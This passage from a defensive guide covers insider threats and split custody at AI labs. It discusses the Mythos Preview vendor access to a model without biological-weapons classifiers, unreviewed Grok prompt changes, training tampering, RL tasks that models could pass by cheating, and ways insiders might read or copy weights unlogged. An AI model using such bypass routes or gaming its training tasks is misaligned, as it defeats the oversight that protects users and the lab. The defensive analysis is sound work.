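To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by a careful person who spread harmless-looking questions over many conversations.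 Anthropic also said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. It would probably have found the problem sooner if switching off a safeguard had needed the same approval as access to a restricted model, with the number of people affected written on the request.

### Job changes, departures and contractors

People who want access will keep asking for it, but nobody at the lab is waiting for access to be removed, so the removal process has to start without a request.

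A departure is the simpler case. NIST's catalog requires an organization to disable a departing person's system access within a period it sets, and to revoke their credentials. NIST adds that an organization may want to disable a person's account before telling them they are being dismissed. At a lab, disabling the main login may not end all of a person's access. Farid might have created an API key, a password that programs use to reach a model, and the key could keep working after his login stops. He might also control a service account or have an agent running overnight. Whoever handles the departure therefore needs a list of everything that gives him access or acts on his behalf, including any storage credentials.

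People who change jobs inside the lab are harder to handle, because their accounts should stay open. NIST requires the organization to review whether someone who transfers still needs their current access. This review is weak because the new manager doesn't know what the old permissions are for, and the old manager no longer cares. It is safer to end every grant on the day of the transfer and have the person ask again for what the new job needs. If Farid has to hand over unfinished work, Grace can approve access that expires after two more weeks. This rule would also have ended Boris's leftover access if the lab had treated the end of the storage move as a change of job.

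A lab's personnel department knows when one of the lab's own employees resigns and can have the login system updated, but only the vendor knows when a vendor's employee resigns. NIST addresses this by requiring outside providers to notify the organization, within a set time, when staff who hold its credentials transfer or leave. A lab should put that duty in the contract but not depend on it, since a vendor with thousands of short-term workers will forget to report some departures. Each grant of access to a vendor's employee should expire after a few weeks unless its sponsor, a named lab employee, renews it. If the sponsor leaves, the lab should suspend the grants until someone else takes responsibility for them.

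A lab can also reduce the amount of access it has to remove by limiting standing access, which stays on whether or not anyone is using it. Anthropic says that a security effort it began in April 2026 cut the number of human and program accounts with standing access to its model weights or its customers' data. If people instead switch on access for each task, a forgotten account is much less useful to whoever finds it.

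### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, but offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The program had a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organizations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

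Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documentation it had viewed. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's source said that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

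At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. A spokesperson said the company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. In that statement, the company did not confirm the forum, the role of the contractor's employee, the date, or the claim about other models.

More became public in August. According to The Next Web's account of the risk report, Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights,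 reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. The month and the vendor route match, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. But The Next Web does not connect the two, and the descriptions of the people differ. Bloomberg's source described a forum that included one contractor's employee, while Anthropic described several contractors.

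Whichever people were involved, the 90 minutes and the several weeks together suggest that the missing control was a comparison of the vendor's actual users with the work Anthropic had given them. Anthropic could cut off access very quickly, but before the tip, nobody there had noticed that the vendor's workers were using models they had no assignment to use.

A lab would fill this gap by making a named employee responsible for each vendor's access. This employee needs a current list of the vendor's users, the model each one may use and the task it is for, as well as the power to cut off one user or the whole vendor without asking the vendor. The vendor's manager can confirm that a worker needs access but should not be able to grant it alone. The lab should issue the accounts itself, or the list will contain only what the vendor chooses to report. Someone other than the responsible employee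 should compare the list with the usage log, because an employee who depends on the vendor to finish a project has a reason to overlook small irregularities.

Stricter approval alone would not have prevented the misuse. A contractor who evaluates models needs access to some model, and any sensible approver would have granted it. But the contractor did not need a way to get from the assigned model to Mythos Preview, so the system has to check every request against that person's own grant. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail." His distinction fairly describes what went wrong. A contract clause limiting workers to their assigned models would be a policy, whereas an architecture would have the model server reject requests from anyone without a grant.

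Other security specialists thought that a leak was bound to happen whatever Anthropic did. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). That is a good reason to keep the list short, but the list is still worth managing, because a lab that can see individual users might discover a leak in a day instead of hearing about it from outsiders. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security teams, likewise calls the techniques ordinary and well known, and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

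In August, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The request followed separate incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during outside tests. Testers should run the model in a sealed environment, keep API keys outside that environment, state what is in scope, and monitor each run as it happens. These are sensible ways to contain a model, but they don't cover which of the tester's employees may use it or who tells Anthropic when one of them leaves.

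### Unauthorized changes to Grok

Everyone in the Mythos Preview case used the model as Anthropic had built it. An insider who changes a model affects everyone else who uses it, so the lab has to control permission to change a model separately from permission to use it.

xAI blamed employees twice in 2025 for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who then led its engineering, said publicly that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

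The May incident was more visible. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said in a public statement that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, which it said the person had circumvented. xAI did not identify the person, but its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review implies that the person was an employee.

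xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Only the additional checks could prevent another such change. A monitoring team shortens the time that a bad prompt stays live, which is valuable when millions of people are reading the answers. Publication lets outsiders act as late reviewers, but only if the published text is the one that Grok is actually running, and readers have no way to confirm this.

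Both accounts come from xAI and may not be reliable, because the company would rather blame one employee than its own management. An outside investigator could check them against a reliable record of who wrote, approved and deployed each prompt. Without such a record, the February and May incidents show that a single person could probably change Grok's instructions, but not who decided to change them.

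In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the chatbot, which it said was live for about 16 hours. xAI did not call the change unauthorized, but the episode is still relevant because it means that instructions could reach Grok from code as well as from the prompt file. A review rule that covers only the prompt file would miss the instructions in code.

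### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The intern worked on the advertising technology team, and the model was part of a research project. ByteDance said the interference did not affect its commercial products or its large language models. It called rumors of a loss of tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated.

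Reuters reported the next month, citing Chinese state media, that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company accused the intern of tampering with code and making unauthorized modifications. These are ByteDance's allegations in a lawsuit and do not by themselves establish what the intern did.

If the allegations are right, a junior, temporary employee could change code that other people's training runs depended on without a second person's approval. Labs often have looser rules for research code than for the code that runs their products, reasonably, because researchers need to try things quickly. The barrier between research and products may have worked here, since ByteDance reported no damage to its products. But tampering with research is serious in itself at a frontier lab, because a corrupted experiment can mislead the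 people who decide how to train the next model without causing a visible failure like Grok's.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a related goal. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by human and AI insiders. One stated reason is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models. Such records might reveal sabotage after the fact, but a lab also needs a rule that stops sabotage from taking effect.

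### Author, reviewer and deployer

Any change to a model or its instructions needs someone to write it, someone to approve it and someone to deploy it (put it into use). These permissions should be kept apart because of what one person could do with two of them.

If an employee can both write and approve a change, they are reviewing their own work, which provides no check and leaves a misleading entry in the log. An employee who can write and deploy changes can skip review entirely. This appears to have happened with Grok in February, when an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone.

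The case for separating approval from deployment is weaker, because a reviewer who deploys can't insert new text without permission to write it. However, she could approve a harmless version and deploy an older, faulty one, or deploy a colleague's unfinished change that nobody else has looked at. The author, reviewer and deployer of a change should therefore be three different people, unless software carries out the deployment and accepts only the exact version the reviewer approved. Two people are then enough, provided neither can alter the software.

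In terms of the k-user rule, a human deployer who examines the change raises k from 2 to 3, so a conspiracy needs three members. Automatic deployment keeps k at 2. Most labs will probably accept a k of 2 for everyday changes, because a human deployer who handles dozens of changes a day isn't examining any of them closely. But having a third person examine changes to the system prompt of a chatbot with millions of users takes little extra effort.

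Dynamic separation suits code review because it lets engineers on the same team review one another's work. The system must cancel an approval if the author later edits the change. Otherwise, the author could get a harmless version approved and then rewrite it.

Labs now have to decide who counts as the author when a model writes the code. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. The author should be the person who gave the agent its task, and the reviewer has to be a different person, not another of the author's agents.

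### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has the best-known example of software that enforces this rule. Borg is the system that runs programs across Google's data centers. Binary Authorization for Borg, which Google first described publicly in 2019, checks where a program came from before Borg will run it. Google built it to reduce the risk from insiders, who might otherwise use their own code to reach users' data. It works in four steps.

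1. An engineer submits a change to Google's central store of source code, and a different engineer has to approve it.
2. A trusted build system turns the approved code into a program. It also produces a signed record of the code it used, which the engineer can't forge.
3. The team responsible for each service sets a policy, for example that every program in the service must come from reviewed code.
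4. When someone tries to start a program, the checking service compares the signed record with the policy and blocks the program if they don't match.

The check happens at deployment, so a program that skipped review won't start, no matter how it got there. xAI says it had a review process in May 2025, but its live system evidently accepted a prompt that had not been through it. Google applies the same checks to configuration files, which control how a program behaves and are very similar to system prompts.

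Google's system also keeps checking programs after they start, in case the policy has changed. Engineers can bypass the check in an emergency, and the system records the bypass so that others can examine it. A team can begin in a mode that only reports violations, to see how many legitimate programs the policy would block before enforcing it. In 2021, Google said that it had used the system for more than eight years and required it for all production work. Enforced review is therefore practical at a very large company. It may be harder at a young lab, because Google could build its system around a single code store and a single system for running programs, and a young lab may have several of each.

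A lab would have to extend the method beyond what Google's original design had to cover. Model weights come from a training run, so the signed record should list the code, data and settings used in that run. The lab could then refuse to deploy weights whose record is missing or names an unapproved dataset. Anthropic has built a prototype of a related check, which runs on live systems and tests whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This would expose someone who had swapped in a different model.

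Training data is harder to review than code, because no one can read billions of documents. The reviewer can check where the data came from and what the author did to it, and the system can record a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later change can be detected. This stops an insider from quietly replacing approved data, but not from poisoning the data before the review.

Reviewers of training tasks also have too much to check. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that shape a model's behavior through rewards, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and required every environment it had fixed to pass a new review. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, such as broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic also found that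 human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. These were honest mistakes, but an insider who wanted to plant a harmful task would have benefited from the same backlog.

Requiring a second person to approve every experiment would slow research severely, and researchers would look for ways around the rule. A workable alternative is to require approval only for changes that can affect anyone else. A researcher can run whatever they like in their own experiment if it can't touch shared code, colleagues' training runs or the data for a model that the lab intends to use. If a change could affect any of these, somebody else has to approve it, and the system should block it until they do.

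## Holding the credentials to stored model weights

Approval rules don't stop an engineer who can open the weight files directly with a storage credential. If Boris can read the newest weights at the hypothetical lab, he can use the model without Henrik's permission.

### Where the weights are

A frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, and a lab has many copies. During training, software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The finished weights go into central storage. Each group of machines that answers users' requests loads its own copy, and a backup program sends another copy to a second site.

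| Place | What opens it | Who can usually get in |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The training job's service account | Researchers who can edit the job |
| Central storage | An administrator's login or an access key | Storage engineers |
| Serving machines | An administrator's login, or physical access | Operations staff and the cloud provider's technicians |
| Backups | The backup program's account and the decryption key | Backup administrators |
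| Stray copies | A researcher's own login | The researcher, and anyone who takes the laptop |

A lab has to find the copies of its model weights before it can decide who should hold the credentials to them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Checkpoints deserve as much attention, because a late one can be nearly as capable as the finished model. Guarding the central store well achieves little if 300 researchers can read the training folder.

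A lab can split custody of the weights by encrypting them and keeping the decryption key in a separate system. A thief then needs permission both to read the file and to use the key. Boris can manage the files without being able to decrypt them, while Ines, a security engineer, controls the key but can't access the storage. The split fails if either of them can administer the other's system, or if the backup program keeps its key next to the backup.

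### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), is the usual starting point for protecting weights. It describes five security levels, each listing measures that should stop a particular class of attacker. The lists are informed judgments that draw heavily on interviews with 32 experts, and nobody has tested them as complete systems.

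| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the lab logs it |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; staff log in with a hardware device |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people approve each full copy; at most 20 people can make one |
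| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits outgoing data; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone |

RAND first addresses insiders at level 3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that wants to make level 5 possible, said her own impression was that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2. If she was right, most labs then lacked the protections that RAND's experts thought necessary against their own staff, though labs may have improved since.

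RAND's experts agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the higher ones. For example, some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's level 3 allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them with limited output. These are reasonable starting figures, but a lab shouldn't treat them as measured thresholds.

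### Keeping approvers, keyholders and users apart

Amara approves exports, so she should not also hold the storage credentials, or she could approve her own theft of the weights. If Boris holds the credentials instead, an export without a matching approval is easy to spot, provided neither of them can edit the log.

Boris should also be unable to use the model unobserved. The serving software, which passes users' requests to the model, also records who asked what. If Boris loads the weights onto a spare machine without that software, he can use the model without being logged. An alarm for outgoing copies would not go off, because the weights have not left the building.

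At level 3, RAND therefore recommends that even authorized people never read the weights directly, and instead work through software that the security team has reviewed. It also recommends that there be no unmonitored way to access a highly capable model. The software review has to consider repeated calls, because an engineer could use a function that returns one weight at a time to collect them all. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) need full access to the weights, so researchers who use them would have to work on an isolated network or accept a limit on what they can take out.

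### Credentials that expire and keys that stay put

Storage credentials should be short-lived, for the same reason a lab limits standing access to its models. For example, Boris asks for access to one folder for one task, a colleague approves the request, and the login system issues a token that expires after an hour.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a version of this idea in a non-binding plan from October 2024. The plan would replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries the fewest permissions possible. An employee would have to confirm their identity with a hardware device, justify the request and get another employee's approval. The plan also calls for fake weights that set off an alarm when someone opens them. Many of RAND's experts doubted that decoys work, and they are unlikely to fool Boris, who knows where the real files are.

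A prepared thief can copy model weights before a short-lived credential expires. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move a terabyte in less than 14 minutes, so a credential that lasts an hour allows enough time. Short-lived credentials are useful mainly because each access requires a new request that someone else sees.

The decryption key needs different treatment because it has to last as long as the files. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and does the decryption internally, so the key never leaves it. Ines can use the device to decrypt files, but she can't copy the key, and she loses the ability to decrypt when the lab removes her permission. The device protects only the key. Once the weights are decrypted, they're in ordinary memory on another machine unless the lab protects that too.

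For level 5, RAND proposes a device that holds the weights. It would answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning but could not output the weights for anyone, whatever their rank. RAND compares it to the devices that protect the master keys of the internet's certificate system. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and it left hard questions unanswered, such as how many devices could share one model during training.

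### Two approvals for every export

Labs sometimes have to copy the full weights, for example to open a new data center. At level 3, several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They also fix the number of copies in advance, and every copy stays inside the lab's access-control system.

Suppose Boris needs to send a model to a new site. He submits a request listing the exact file, the destination and the number of copies, and Amara and Henrik both approve it. The export system then allows only that transfer. Since neither approver can run the transfer and Boris can't approve it, stealing the model this way would require all three people.

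Boris could get around the rule by changing the software that enforces it. RAND therefore requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no "force" option that lets an engineer skip the second approval. At Level 4, a change to the software that controls access to the weights also cannot take effect until at least 24 hours after it is proposed. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight, while both employees were asleep. The delay also gives honest colleagues a day to notice a change that two insiders agreed on.

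### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are unusually large for something so valuable, so the lab can also defend them by limiting how much data leaves a protected machine. Researchers can still run any code they like on that machine.

RAND gives two examples of such limits. One keeps total output per year below 1% of the weights' size. The other gives each researcher 1 gigabyte a month and allows perhaps 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, the first permits 10 gigabytes a year in total and the second permits 600.

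A thief may not need the whole file, because versions of a model that store each weight in 4 bits still perform decently. A 1-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 gigabytes. With a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher would need almost 21 years to send that out. Ten researchers together would need about two years, and 50 would need five months. A personal quota therefore protects well against one insider but poorly against an attacker who controls many accounts, so the lab also needs a limit on the total. RAND advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, in case thieves find better ways to compress them.

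Limits on outgoing data are much harder to apply to machines that serve the public. Level 4 would use hardware to cap all data leaving a protected site at a small share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. A data center that sends a million users 1,000 words each per day produces about 6 gigabytes of text daily and would reach the cap in just over a week. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are useful at all. The limits look most useful for storage and research machines, where large outgoing transfers are rare.

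### Encrypted memory during use

Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while a model is running, because the machine has to decrypt them to use them. An administrator of that machine, or a technician who can open its case, might then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected area of the hardware, so the person who runs the machine can't read them.

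The protection depends on what code runs inside the area. RAND says that the area must generate the key itself and keep it there, and must run only code that the lab has audited and signed. That code may output the model's answers but never the weights. Signing code is another duty to separate, because whoever does it could sign a version that outputs the weights. The people who sign code should not run the machines, and no one should be able to sign alone.

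Experts who disagreed about much else told RAND that confidential computing was the natural next step. In 2024, the versions for AI chips were immature and didn't protect against physical attacks. A lab that rents machines should check whether the version it uses does, because the cloud provider's staff have physical access to hardware that the lab's own staff may never see.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

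A lab needs some keys only rarely, such as the master key for its backups. One person who holds the whole key can steal the backups, but if the key is cut into five pieces, losing any one piece makes it unrecoverable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It divides a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it, but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

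The method relies on a fact from school algebra. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. For a quorum of 3 out of 5, the lab hides the secret S in a quadratic:

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² (mod p)

Here p is a prime larger than any possible secret, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The lab picks a₁ and a₂ at random between 0 and p − 1. It gives the five keyholders one value each, f(1) through f(5), and then destroys the polynomial.

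Take p = 31, S = 13, a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 5. The first share is 13 + 7 + 5 = 25. The second is 13 + 14 + 20 = 47, which leaves 16 after subtracting 31. The remaining shares are 17, 28 and 18. When the first three keyholders meet, they calculate

S = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 75 − 48 + 17 = 44, which leaves 13.

This formula works for any quadratic because the terms with a₁ and a₂ cancel out. Other groups of three have different multipliers but give the same answer.

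The formula also shows why two people learn nothing about S. With only the first two shares, they know that S equals 27 + f(3), minus 31 if necessary. But f(3) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 30, so S is too. More computing power wouldn't help them, since the missing information isn't in their shares. A real key is a number with almost 80 digits, but the arithmetic is the same.

Shamir's scheme exposes the whole key to whoever creates the shares and to the machine that later combines them. The lab should create and combine the shares on an isolated machine with several people watching, or inside a hardware security module. With threshold cryptography, each keyholder's device computes part of a decryption or signature, so nobody ever assembles the full key.

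Keyholders who leave may have kept copies of their shares, so after each departure the lab should create a new key, re-encrypt the backups with it and destroy all versions that the old key can open.

### Choosing the quorum

A higher quorum is harder to corrupt but more likely to fail when people are away. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given keyholder, and each keyholder is unavailable 10% of the time, all independently. For a 3-of-5 quorum, the chance that the attacker controls exactly three is

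10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five. Adding the tiny chances of controlling four or five gives about 0.001%. Too few people are available when three or more are away, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

| Arrangement | Attacker controls enough keyholders | Too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
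| 3 of 5 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005%, or 1 in 20 million | 8.1% |

Every quorum in the table beats a single keyholder on both counts. A two-of-five quorum almost never locks the lab out, but a dishonest keyholder needs only one accomplice. A four-of-five quorum locks the lab out about one time in twelve, and staff who keep getting locked out will ask for emergency access until it becomes the normal route. Three of five is a sensible default for a backup key or a large export.

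The very small percentages depend on keyholders being compromised independently, which is the weakest assumption. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that one event exposes all five keyholders, such as a flaw in the device they all use or an administrator who can reset all their logins. The risk for 3 of 5 then rises from about 0.001% to 0.1%. The risk for 4 of 5 also rises to 0.1%, so requiring a fourth keyholder adds almost no protection. The lab would then gain more by choosing keyholders with different managers, offices and devices than by raising the quorum.

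Recruitment can also affect several people at once. RAND warns that a foreign intelligence service can fit its story to an employee's beliefs, for example by posing as a group that wants to slow AI progress. Five keyholders who share an office and a political outlook may all find the same story convincing. Keyholders also tend to be away at the same time, particularly in the last week of December.

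A lost share is more serious than an absent keyholder. If the key requires four of five shares, losing two makes it permanently unrecoverable. At level 5, RAND allows no recovery route, because any such route is another way to get the key. A lab that follows this advice should choose a quorum that can still be met after at least two shares are lost, and regularly check that each keyholder still has their share.

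### What labs have promised about insiders

Anthropic has published the most detailed position on insiders, and it has changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed ASL-3, the set of protections the company was then adopting for more dangerous models, by promising robust controls against "basic" insiders and putting "sophisticated" ones out of scope. The policy defined basic insiders as those with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and sophisticated insiders as those who had such access or could request it.

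The labels are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill, so Boris would count as sophisticated on his first day. The exclusion therefore covered nearly everyone who could hold a storage credential, the group that split custody is meant to restrain.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons-related models came from large numbers of people using them without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument about likelihood is fair, but one thief who publishes the weights could also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and the lab could not patch a leaked copy as it can patch a jailbreak.

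The exclusion also led to a public dispute about who counts as an insider. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and that its models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that such a team at a cloud provider, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights, which would put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

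Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all its cloud deployments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the 2025 exclusion put the scenario out of scope. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which is based on authorized access, and doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners. Habryka answered that everyone he had consulted outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean the company's own people. He estimated that the excluded group had 2,000 to 3,000 people under the broad reading and 50 to 100 under the narrow one. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to weights.

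CISA's definition supports counting a cloud provider's staff as insiders, so Karnofsky has the stronger case about the word's meaning. Habryka's complaint about the policy still stands, because readers could not tell from the policy how many people it excluded. Habryka did not think the theft was likely. He estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

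Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. The company's plan keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also includes the central records planned in the Frontier Safety Roadmap and research into unusually strong security.

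The industry recommendations go much further. Once models can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Controls would have to apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and security for the weights would probably have to match RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, so the document is good evidence of what Anthropic considers necessary, but not evidence that it has put split custody in place.

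In a June 2024 post on its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person and expired unless renewed. Describing a working control is more useful than stating a goal, although outsiders can't see how often people bypass it. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND leaves insiders out of level 2, a lab could meet the level 2 recommendation without any defense against its own storage engineers.

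### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at a frontier AI developer involved confidential files rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the chips that train AI models. According to his indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection.

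The former Google engineer took more than 2,000 pages, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the network cards that connect its machines. During this time he was secretly working with two companies in China, one of which he had founded.

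Google found the main theft by accident. In December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. It searched his network history only after that, and found the year of earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while he was abroad.

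Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft and later expanded the charges. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

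### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

The other case is a civil suit that xAI filed in a federal court in California in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop Grok. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files in July, shortly after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. According to the complaint, Li admitted at a meeting on August 14 that he had taken files and tried to cover his tracks, and xAI later found more material on his devices that he hadn't mentioned. These are one side's claims, and they concern trade secrets about Grok, not a theft of its weights.

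### What split credentials would have changed

Splitting the credentials for the weights would probably have changed nothing in either case. Ding could read Google's documents because of his job, so he needed neither a second person's key nor approval to export them. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him either, since 2,000 pages of text would probably fit within RAND's 1-gigabyte quota for a single month. These controls would have mattered only if he had also tried to take a model.

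*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. A lab can lock weights in a few places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a few sentences. In terms of the k-user rule, k is 1 for anything a single employee knows in full, and no arrangement of keys can raise it.

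The nearest equivalent to splitting a key is to divide the knowledge, so that few people know every part of a design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this compartmentalization their central principle. It begins at level 2, which limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments that the login system enforces, controls on copying text between applications, and software that looks for confidential data leaving the network. The last two measures directly address Ding's method and might have stopped him or exposed him much earlier.

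At level 4, two people must be present for access to the most sensitive material. Employees must also take vacations and rotate duties, so that someone else does their work and may notice irregularities. An internal coding assistant that can read every compartment could undo much of this protection, just as a shared agent could restore Boris's old permissions.

Dividing knowledge among staff disrupts research more than dividing the keys to the weights, because researchers can do almost all of their work without being able to copy the weights but slow down when they can't read one another's results. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization common in government secrecy programs would be prohibitively expensive for AI labs. A lab can therefore apply strict split custody to its weights now, with modest disruption, and reserve the strictest compartments for the few techniques that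 would most help a competitor or a hostile state.

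## Keeping logs and investigations independent

Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads because it still had a record of his network activity from more than a year earlier. If Ding had controlled that record, he could have deleted it. A lab therefore has to decide what to log, who can alter the log, and who investigates when something in it looks wrong.

### What the log must contain

An investigator who starts with a leaked file or a dangerous answer has to trace it to a person. NIST requires each log entry to show the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, reproduces this rule and the rest of NIST's logging controls in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. To reconstruct misuse of a model, a lab needs entries for five kinds of event.

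| Event | What the entry should show | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Access grant | Who asked, who approved, the purpose and the end date | Whether the person's use matched the purpose |
| Model query | The user and any agent acting for them, the model version, the safeguards in force, and the full request and answer | What the person wanted and whether the model supplied it |
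| Credential use | The credential, the person or program using it, the file, and how much data went where | Whether someone copied the weights |
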